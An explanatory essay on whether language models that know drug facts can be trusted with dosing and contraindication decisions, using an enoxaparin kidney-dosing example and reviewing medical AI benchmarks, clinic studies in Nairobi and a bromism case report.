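# Can a language model that knows a drug's side effects be trusted with doses and contraindications?

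## From a fact about a drug to a decision about a patient

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on these models, and people ask them what a medicine is for, what it does to the stomach, and whether it mixes with another one. The models are good at answering general questions like these. Researchers disagree about whether that justifies trusting a model's answers on whether a particular patient should take a drug, and at what dose.

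A language model answers a drug question by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment and adding it to the answer. It looks nothing up unless its makers have added tools for that. It can still produce the correct statement that ibuprofen may irritate the stomach, because that fact appears on many pages of its training text. Some products add retrieval, in which software finds a relevant passage, such as part of a drug label, and supplies it to the model with the question. Some can also run a calculator. But an individual patient's age, blood results and other tablets appear in no textbook, so the model has to combine them with the general fact about the drug when it answers.

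### The vocabulary

Enoxaparin, an injected drug that slows blood clotting, illustrates most of the terms. A side effect is an unwanted effect a drug can have at ordinary doses, and enoxaparin's main one is bleeding. A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which a clinician should not give a drug because the expected harm outweighs the benefit. The US label for the branded product, Sanofi-Aventis' *Lovenox Injection*, lists several, including active major bleeding, allergy to heparin or pork products, and an immune reaction to heparin within the past 100 days that lowered the patient's platelet count. A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or level of another. Ibuprofen and related painkillers also interfere with clotting, so they add to the risk of bleeding around the spine when a patient on enoxaparin has a spinal injection.

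The dose range is the range of amounts in which a drug helps without undue harm, and it depends on what the drug is being used for. Enoxaparin's label recommends 40 mg once a day to prevent clots in a patient confined to bed by acute illness, but 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours to treat an existing clot in a leg. All of this comes from the drug label, a long technical document that contains the manufacturer's prescribing information and is approved by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

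Stating any of these facts is recall, while application means using one with a patient's details to reach a decision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to separate the two when they wrote wrong options for the multiple-choice questions in *RxEval*, their test of prescribing built from hospital records. For a patient with pneumonia, they rejected the antibiotic nitrofurantoin as too easy an option, because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone and general knowledge is enough to rule it out. They kept amoxicillin-clavulanate, which does treat pneumonia and was wrong only because of this patient's penicillin allergy, which the record mentioned.

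### The steps

Getting from the fact to the decision takes roughly seven steps. Clinicians combine several of them, but an error in any one can make the decision wrong.

1. Find the patient details that matter. The records in *RxEval* contain past illnesses, allergies and medicines taken at home, followed by a timeline of laboratory results, procedures, scans and earlier prescriptions. Only a few lines may bear on the drug in question.
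2. Notice what is missing. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected everyday questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen. One person wanted to know whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg had not worked well enough. Nobody can answer that without knowing when the first dose was.
3. Pick the rule that applies. One drug may have different dosing rules for different illnesses.
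4. Check the rule's threshold and its exceptions. Allergy to the preservative benzyl alcohol rules out enoxaparin from the multiple-dose vial, for instance, but not from the prefilled syringe, which contains none.
5. Calculate, where the rule depends on weight, kidney function or the total over 24 hours.
6. Weigh harm against benefit. Some rules end in a judgement. If a patient's immune reaction to heparin is more than 100 days old and no antibodies remain, the label permits enoxaparin, but only after a careful assessment of benefit and risk and a look at alternatives.
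7. Plan the change and its monitoring: what to stop, what to start, which blood tests to order and when.

A model can recall a limit correctly and still fail at step 4. Kousar and colleagues describe a person who asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, approved the plan. It had checked the plan against the correct daily maximum of 4,000 mg but overlooked the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

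### Two women and one drug

Suppose two women each have a clot in a deep vein of the leg and can be treated at home. Both weigh 50 kg and have a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. One woman is 82 and the other is 62.

The kidneys also help to clear enoxaparin, so the dose depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate in millilitres per minute of how fast the kidneys clear the blood. The usual way to estimate it is the Cockcroft-Gault formula of 1976:

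$$\text{creatinine clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times \text{serum creatinine in mg/dL}} \quad (\times\ 0.85 \text{ for women})$$

For the older woman, this comes to (58 × 50) / (72 × 1.2) × 0.85, or about 28.5 mL/min. For the younger woman, 78 replaces 58 and the result is about 38.4 mL/min.

The current US label for the generic version, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), sets the treatment dose at 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, or 1 mg/kg once a day if the patient's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min.

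| | Woman of 82 | Woman of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine clearance | 28.5 mL/min | 38.4 mL/min |
| Dose on the label | 50 mg once a day | 50 mg every 12 hours |
| Total per day | 50 mg | 100 mg |
| Main side effect | Bleeding | Bleeding |

The last row is what a model returns when asked for the side effects of enoxaparin. It is correct for both women, but it does not help in choosing between daily doses of 50 mg and 100 mg.

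Mistakes in either direction matter. According to the Lovenox label, patients with a clearance below 30 mL/min had on average 65% more exposure to the drug's anticlotting effect after repeated doses of 40 mg a day. If about the same holds at treatment doses, the twice-daily schedule would give the older woman well over the intended effect, putting her at risk of bleeding. The once-daily schedule would give the younger woman half the recommended treatment for a clot that could travel to her lungs. Even on the right schedule, she would need frequent checks for signs of bleeding, which the label calls for at clearances between 30 and 50 mL/min, although it recommends no dose reduction in that range.

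For hospital patients with adequate kidney function, the label also allows 1.5 mg/kg once a day, which would be 75 mg for the younger woman. The twofold difference in the example therefore applies only to the twice-daily schedule.

The older woman is also close to the cut-off. If the laboratory had reported her creatinine as 1.1 instead of 1.2, her clearance would be 31.1 and she would qualify for the full dose on the label. She would also qualify if she weighed three kilograms more. NIDDK's *Determining Drug Dosing in Adults with Chronic Kidney Disease*, guidance from the US government's kidney institute, recommends that clinicians consider a more accurate equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, when a patient is this near a cut-off.

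The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* notes that the formula is based on data from 249 white men, and that its 15% reduction for women was estimated without measurements. Laboratories have since changed their methods and now report creatinine values about 12% lower on average, which makes kidney function look better than it would have in the older studies behind many dosing rules. The foundation wants prescribers to move to newer equations.

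NIDDK cites a large 2009 simulation in which the choice of equation made little difference to the dose for most patients and most drugs. The disagreement is larger among older people. In *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function*, Thomas, Glidewell and colleagues (2025) cite a figure of 22% whose prescribing decisions would differ depending on the equation and how the prescriber handled body weight. A test that marks a model wrong on a patient at 28.5 mL/min should therefore specify which equation to use.

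Answer keys can also be wrong in simpler ways. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues write that heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment but enoxaparin is not. The enoxaparin label gives a reduced dose for these patients and does not list kidney impairment as a contraindication. Someone who had memorised the footnote would withhold a drug that the label allows.

The older woman also illustrates step 3. Suppose her doctor is considering apixaban, an anticlotting tablet. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* (Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues, 2026) gives the dosing rules. For preventing strokes in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the dose falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. She meets the first two. For treating a clot, these criteria don't apply, and she would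 take 10 mg twice a day for a week and then 5 mg twice a day, with caution because of her kidneys. So a model could recall the reduction rule and correctly work out that she meets its criteria, but still underdose her for a clot, because the rule is for atrial fibrillation.

Human prescribers often fail to match a drug or its dose to a patient's kidney function. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of older patients in primary care. The share of patients taking at least one medicine that was unsuitable, or at an unsuitable dose, for their kidney function ranged from 0.6% to 49.1%, with a median of 24.9%. Only five studies looked at harm, and their results were mixed, so the median is not a rate of injury. Because these errors are common, a fair test of a model compares it with ordinary practice as well as with a perfect reading of the label.

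### What "trusted" can mean

Trusting a model to inform a reader means expecting it to describe a drug correctly and clearly, which mostly requires recall. Leaving out a rare side effect is a real fault, but the reader has not yet acted and can still ask a pharmacist.

Trusting a model to advise a clinician who makes the decision is more demanding, because the advice concerns a particular patient and has to remain correct through all seven steps. The clinician can correct only the errors she notices. Calibration would help her a good deal, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

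When no one reviews a model's decision about a patient, the model itself has to detect that the creatinine result is missing or three months old. There also has to be a way to make sure the follow-up blood test happens.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% use them for information about treatments. The survey had no separate question about medicines, so 22% is the nearest available figure. The detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that 51% of adults use chatbots at all, so about two thirds of chatbot users bring health questions to them. Of those who do, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. These ratings measure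 how helpful the answers seem to readers, most of whom have no way to check a dose.

PBS reported a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, in which about 8 in 10 US adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 from AI tools. But 15% of adults in the Pew survey use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. And when someone asks a chatbot whether to take more paracetamol, gets a yes and swallows the tablets, the chatbot has in effect made the decision alone, even if its makers meant it only to inform.

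There are three views on whether a model that knows drugs well can be trusted with doses and contraindications. The first is that it can, because knowing the facts is most of what a prescriber needs. The second is that reciting facts is little evidence that a model can prescribe, and that only tests on patients' cases can show whether it applies what it knows. The third is that a model should not be trusted by itself, however well it scores, but only as part of a system in which something else, such as a dosing calculator or a pharmacist, checks its answers.

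Researchers can test much of what is in dispute. They can check whether a model's answer changes when the patient's age is changed from 62 to 82, whether its doses are correct, and whether its confidence falls when they are wrong. They can also check whether its errors come from missing knowledge or from misapplying a rule it has learned, and medication reviews in Britain's National Health Service offer evidence on this.

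## The view that strong drug knowledge earns trust

The first view starts from the fact that good prescribing requires knowledge. Even a careful prescriber can't adjust an 82-year-old woman's enoxaparin dose without knowing that the kidneys clear the drug. Language models now have a great deal of this knowledge, and models with more of it also tend to make better decisions. A clinician making the decision instead may also be wrong. If a model would prescribe better on average than whoever would otherwise see the patient, waiting for a model that never errs means accepting avoidable harm.

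Someone who holds this view can accept that recalling drug facts and applying them are different abilities. She only has to think that the two are correlated strongly enough for a model's recall to be a fair guide to how well it applies those facts.

### From exams to conversations

The early evidence came from exams such as MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM answered 67.2% of them correctly in late 2022, somewhat above the usual pass mark of about 60%, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023. By the end of 2025, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) reported in *First, do NOHARM* that models had saturated such tests, meaning that scores were too close to the top to separate a good model from a better one.

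People who ask a chatbot about their tablets may not supply the relevant details, and they don't offer a short list of possible answers, as an exam question does. OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test models in conditions closer to real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of points that doctors think a good answer should make or avoid, and the model GPT-4.1 marks the answer against it. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32%, and its newer o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 60%.

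Scores for more recent models are harder to interpret. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page, which collects published results, gives 57.0 for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. This score is adjusted for length, because a long answer can pick up points by mentioning everything, so it isn't directly comparable with o3's higher score. HealthBench Professional is a harder version with 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' own chats. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on it in July 2026, according to LLM Reference, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

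These scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles drug questions. HealthBench awards points for communication, completeness and following instructions as well as for accuracy, so a model could lose points for a wrong dose and still score well overall.

Direct comparisons with physicians support the view more strongly. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A second panel of physicians then judged 3,500 answers from physicians and models. The panel preferred the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free ChatGPT users at the time, and found that it less often failed to ask for information it needed. Asking for such information matters a good deal when someone wants to know about taking another dose of paracetamol. However, OpenAI was testing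 its own product, and most doctors don't answer strangers' questions in writing as their main work.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compare physicians with models. Three of them scored plans for managing a patient, either alongside diagnoses or instead of them: Goh and colleagues (2025), Brodeur and colleagues (2026) and Liévin and colleagues (2026).

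| Study | Model | Physicians | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1 | 34% | not listed | 89% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, with extra training | 72% | not listed | 95% |

Physicians scored about the same in the first two rows. If that means the cases were about equally hard, most of the jump from 43.7% to 89% comes from the better model. The third row is the closest to prescribing, because its scenarios ran over several visits and involved clinical guidelines and drug formularies (reference lists of medicines). Its percentages are the share of first-visit plans that were appropriate overall. But the patients were actors, the physicians had to use an unfamiliar text chat, and nobody had to search a real patient's chart.

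### Whether knowledge and good decisions go together

This view depends on a link between what a model knows and how well it decides, and Wu and colleagues measured one. In the first version of their work, from December 2025, they scored the safety of 31 models' recommendations on the same 100 cases and compared these scores with the models' results on other tests. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Safety therefore shares about 40% of its variation with each measure, a figure found by squaring the correlation.

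Scores on MedQA, the only test of medical knowledge in the comparison, showed no significant correlation with safety, which is awkward for the view. They did correlate with what Wu and colleagues call restraint, the habit of not recommending tests and treatments of doubtful value. Saturation may partly explain the missing correlation with safety, since a test on which nearly every model does well can't predict much. Even so, the evidence favours a weaker claim than the view needs, that generally capable models tend to give safer advice and that a medical exam score adds little as a predictor of safety.

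More capable models also do better on other tests. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests diagnostic safety on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models with 73.5, barely ahead of several other 2026 models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored −116.6, which is lower than the score for escalating every patient. Newer models also do better than older ones on pairs of cases that differ in a single patient detail. In one set of NHS records, a model noticed that something was wrong in every patient who had a medication problem.

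### How often people get it wrong

In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that medication errors cause at least one death a day and about 1.3 million injuries a year in the United States, and that they cost 42 billion dollars a year worldwide. A later WHO review found that as many as one patient in 20 suffers avoidable harm from medicines, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Issues New Guidance for Reducing Avoidable Harm from Medicines*.

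The most detailed estimate, from the health economics research unit EEPRU, puts medication errors in England at 237 million a year. Of these, 72% have little or no potential for harm, which leaves 66 million that could affect someone's health. The figures cover errors at every stage of using a medicine, including dispensing, giving the drug and monitoring the patient. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and burden of medication error* attributes 34% of the 66 million, or about 22 million errors a year, to prescribing in primary care. The cost and deaths in the title of BMJ Group's *Avoidable consequences cost NHS upwards of £98 million and 1700+ lives* are annual figures.

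These numbers are strong evidence that ordinary prescribing is flawed, but they are less useful as a standard for judging a model. The English figure is calculated from rates in separate studies, and EEPRU doesn't know how many of the errors someone catches before they reach a patient. It is also a count, and comparing a model with it would require the share of prescriptions that are wrong, judged by the standard applied to the model. The closest available figure is probably from Thomas and colleagues' review of prescribing and kidney function, a median of about a quarter of older patients.

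Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they cause. 1,700 deaths from 66 million potentially harmful errors is about one death per 39,000 errors. A model could therefore make far fewer errors than clinicians and still do more harm, if a larger share of its errors were dangerous.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Most of the comparisons so far took place on paper, but Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a model in working clinics. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on top of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was soon surpassed as OpenAI's most capable model, but it answered quickly enough to be useful during a visit.

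AI Consult runs in the background while the clinical officer fills in the electronic record. Whenever she finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the model the notes so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning she may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up she has to acknowledge before going on.

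Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the team compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked anonymized records from both groups for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines and more often included follow-up plans and advice to the patient.

The 13% reduction is relative. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Together these figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. The comparison with unaided clinicians clearly favours using the model, but clinicians who had it still made a treatment error in nearly half of their visits.

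In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which makes an improvement hard to detect. The reviewers were also judging the care from notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

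Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again with GPT-4o. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit remains possible.

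Expert reviewers again preferred the treatment plans written with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate plan were 1.7 times as high. However, the team found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or the misuse of malaria drugs, though few patients were eligible for either check. Penda was already an unusually well-run network with regular audits, so the tool may have had less to improve.

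The trial's data on its alerts offer the most support for this view. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision to follow the advice or not unjustified in 71.6% of the visits. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the earlier study, and that reviewers thought following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. A defender of the view can fairly say that the clinicians' handling of the alerts was the weaker part of this system.

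The alerts can also work as intended. One clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

### Harm on paper

NOHARM, the test by Wu and colleagues, measures how often a model's advice could hurt someone. It is based on 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, with details changed to protect the patients' identities. For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each option from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an option rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3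 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her blood pressure and heart rate had become unstable and her skin had turned blue. She wanted to continue the drug, and her doctor asked whether she could. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, suggested going ahead slowly, with other drugs beforehand to dampen the reaction. GPT-5.5, from 2026, advised withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in its plan. This is close to a contraindication because the general fact that nivolumab can cause infusion reactions did not settle what to do for her.

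The revised version of July 2026 adds 1,000 variants of the cases and newer models. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. A dummy entry that recommended doing nothing scored 37%, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the best system as LiSA, its own product for clinicians. LiSA retrieves medical references before it answers, so its 2.9% is not evidence that a model relying on memory would be as safe.

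The first version, which used an older scoring scheme, gives more detail on individual models. The five best made between 11.8 and 14.6 severe errors per 100 cases. They were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and an earlier version of LiSA. OpenAI's small models o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini made about 40.

Companies have argued over the ranking. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, reported that Doximity's assistant came first, but AMBOSS says LiSA beat it. The head of rival company OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had allowed a re-test. The omissions matter more than the order of the top few. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who helps run Doximity's review programme, told Lazarus that errors of omission should be as close to zero as possible.

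In the first version, ten specialists in internal medicine worked through 30 of the cases with reference books and the internet but no AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. In April 2026 the team ran a larger experiment in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with whatever they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but many physicians hardly used it, and they often left out its good recommendations. Had they added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or GPT-5.4's alone, because the physicians and the model made different mistakes.

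NOHARM supports the view on management in general, but less so on doses and contraindications. Giving a drug that the patient shouldn't have is an error of commission, and those make up less than a fifth of the severe errors. That is good news, but it also means that the models differ mostly in whether they leave out a test, a warning or a follow-up visit. In the main score, a model that names the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit, as it would for recommending enoxaparin every 12 hours instead of once a day for the 82-year-old woman with the clot.

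The variants have a similar limit. Specialists chose changes that should not affect the recommendation, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, so a model does well by keeping its recommendation the same. To answer correctly for both the 82-year-old woman and the 62-year-old woman, a model must instead change its answer when a detail requires it.

Some of the omissions may also be artefacts of the grading, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

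### Averages and single decisions

Suppose that clinicians get the dose wrong for 10 patients in 100 and a model gets it wrong for 5. If those 5 are among the clinicians' 10, replacing the clinicians with the model harms no additional patients. If they are 5 different patients, the change spares 10 people and harms 5 who would have been fine. The error rates are the same in both cases. The NOHARM experiment suggests that the second case is at least partly realistic, because the physicians and GPT-5.4 missed different things.

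A model can also score well on average without ever applying a particular rule. For example, a model that ignored kidney function when dosing enoxaparin for a clot would still give the right dose to every patient with a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min or more, provided it got the weight right. On average, it might well be more accurate than a busy clinician who adjusts for kidney function but sometimes makes arithmetic errors. But it would give twice the recommended daily dose to every patient with a lower clearance, like the 82-year-old woman.

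The Nairobi results leave a different gap. They show that clinicians write better treatment plans when a model checks their work, but not how safe the model would be without a clinician. When a clinician makes the decisions, a bad alert does harm only if the clinician acts on it, and a missed problem usually leaves the patient no worse off than without the model. Without the clinician, both kinds of error would reach the patient directly, and the 4% of red alerts that the panel judged unsafe or inappropriate would become treatment decisions.

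Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that all of this applies to clinicians too. No hospital can predict which of a doctor's prescriptions next week will be wrong, and a doctor who is usually right may still never have learned a particular rule. Patients trust doctors anyway, and the English figures suggest that they often do so more than is warranted. Requiring a guarantee for each decision only from models would keep a model out of use even if it prescribed better than doctors. The reply is strongest where there is no doctor to compare the model with. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

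This argument succeeds against anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't show that knowledge is enough, because clinicians need more than knowledge too. Kenya's clinical officers spend a year treating patients under supervision after their studies. If models should meet the same standard, they need an equivalent of that year. The Nairobi studies provide evidence from supervised practice with one model from 2024.

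A doctor who has never learned to check kidney function endangers her own patients, but the same gap in a model behind ChatGPT could affect anyone who asks it about a drug that requires the check. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Its developers could correct the gap for everyone at once, which is impossible with doctors, but they would first have to find it. That requires testing the model on the specific rule in cases where it applies, and neither MedQA nor HealthBench reports results in that form.

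## The view that reciting facts says little about prescribing

People who think recall is weak evidence of prescribing ability base their case on the fact that a test score is evidence about whatever the test made the model do. The question "What are the side effects of enoxaparin?" gives the model the drug and the topic but no patient. Medical texts mention enoxaparin and bleeding together so often that a model can answer correctly from that association alone. As in the example of the two women with clots, that answer doesn't help choose a dose.

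Making a recall question harder doesn't bring it much closer to prescribing. Suppose it asks for the treatment dose of enoxaparin when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The fact is more obscure, but whoever wrote the question has already found the creatinine result, calculated the clearance and chosen the rule for treating a clot rather than preventing one, so the model only has to supply the dose.

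A test can predict an ability it doesn't exercise, and licensing boards rely on this when they give future doctors written exams. But medical students who pass have usually also spent years on hospital wards, where they learned the facts along with how to use them. A language model is trained differently, so researchers have to measure the link between its test scores and its clinical ability again instead of assuming it. Wu and colleagues did so and found no significant correlation between MedQA scores and safety.

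A model that recites side effects perfectly might also be an excellent prescriber, but the recitation is weak evidence that it is.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during three weeks in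 hospital.

The man said he had read in the chat that bromide can take the place of chloride. That is true for some purposes, and it would have been marked correct on a test of chemical knowledge. His doctors think the answer probably concerned a use such as cleaning. In food, the same swap causes bromism, a poisoning that can produce psychosis.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what the man asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning in the answer. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, bromide was among its suggestions. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. When Live Science asked OpenAI to comment for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a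 spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which exclude diagnosis and treatment from the intended uses.

One case with a missing transcript can't show how often this happens, and both candidate models are several generations old. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians suggests that newer models are better at asking for context. The case still illustrates that a factually correct sentence can be a dangerous answer, depending on who is asking and why.

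### How a model can get an exam question right

Exam questions challenge this view more than simple recall questions do, because in MedQA the model must choose a diagnosis or a next step for a described patient. But the exam also lists the right answer among the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, point out that a model can reach the same score by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training text.

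In September 2026, researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 questions from three medical exam collections, first with the answer options and then without. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without. Every model's accuracy fell by at least about 24 points, and it fell most for two versions of MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training.

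Guessing explains part of the difference. A model that knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and picked at random among four options for the rest would score about 63%. The other 19 points must come from using the options in some other way. Some of those points don't reflect missing knowledge, because options show how specific an answer should be, and a sensible free-text answer can fail to match the key. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided which free-text answers matched, and an expert who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 49. Still, a prescriber treating a patient with a clot isn't given four options that are certain to include the right treatment.

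The same experiment counts against a cruder criticism, that models have simply memorised the exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. With the options present, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. But each model answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions correctly despite being unable to reconstruct them. This makes memory an unlikely explanation for most of the score, though a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model.

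The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 answered five-option questions about medical images without seeing the images. It got 37.7% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the four wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20%. The written part of each question had not changed, so it was probably not the source of the earlier advantage.

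### Taking the right answer away

The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In March and April 2025, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers argued that a model that works out the answer should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed.

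All six models did worse. Of the two models designed to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points.

People also do worse on such questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite research on students whose average score fell by about a third, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was the right answer. Tam and colleagues found falls of 30–50% across 28 models on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Students presumably reason, and their scores fall too, so a lower score on the altered questions can't by itself distinguish pattern matching from reasoning.

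Tam and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this type. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Since the training added little knowledge, much of the original loss in accuracy probably came from a tendency to pick the most plausible option. That tendency would matter in prescribing, where sometimes none of the drugs under consideration is suitable.

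A later audit, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), used a similar change along with five others. It tested mostly 2025 models and overturned a median of 94% of their correct MedQA answers. But the software used each reply to choose new changes, for up to five rounds or until the model failed. The figure therefore measures how easily someone can mislead a model and is weak evidence of its ordinary error rate.

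### The review of 39 benchmarks

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, by Gong, Bang and colleagues, is the widest survey of evidence for this view. They searched the literature up to August 2025 and found 39 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in clinical medicine. They classed 21 as knowledge tests, which ask for medical facts or come from exams, and 15 as practice tests, which involve clinical reasoning, records or conversations. The other three mixed the two.

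Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. MedAgentBench, at the top of the practice range, sets 300 tasks in a simulated hospital records system, and Claude 3.5 completed 70% of them. DiagnosisArena, at the bottom, is a set of difficult cases from medical journals, and o3-mini named the right diagnosis in 46% of them. Gong and colleagues put the gap at 39 to 45 percentage points and conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

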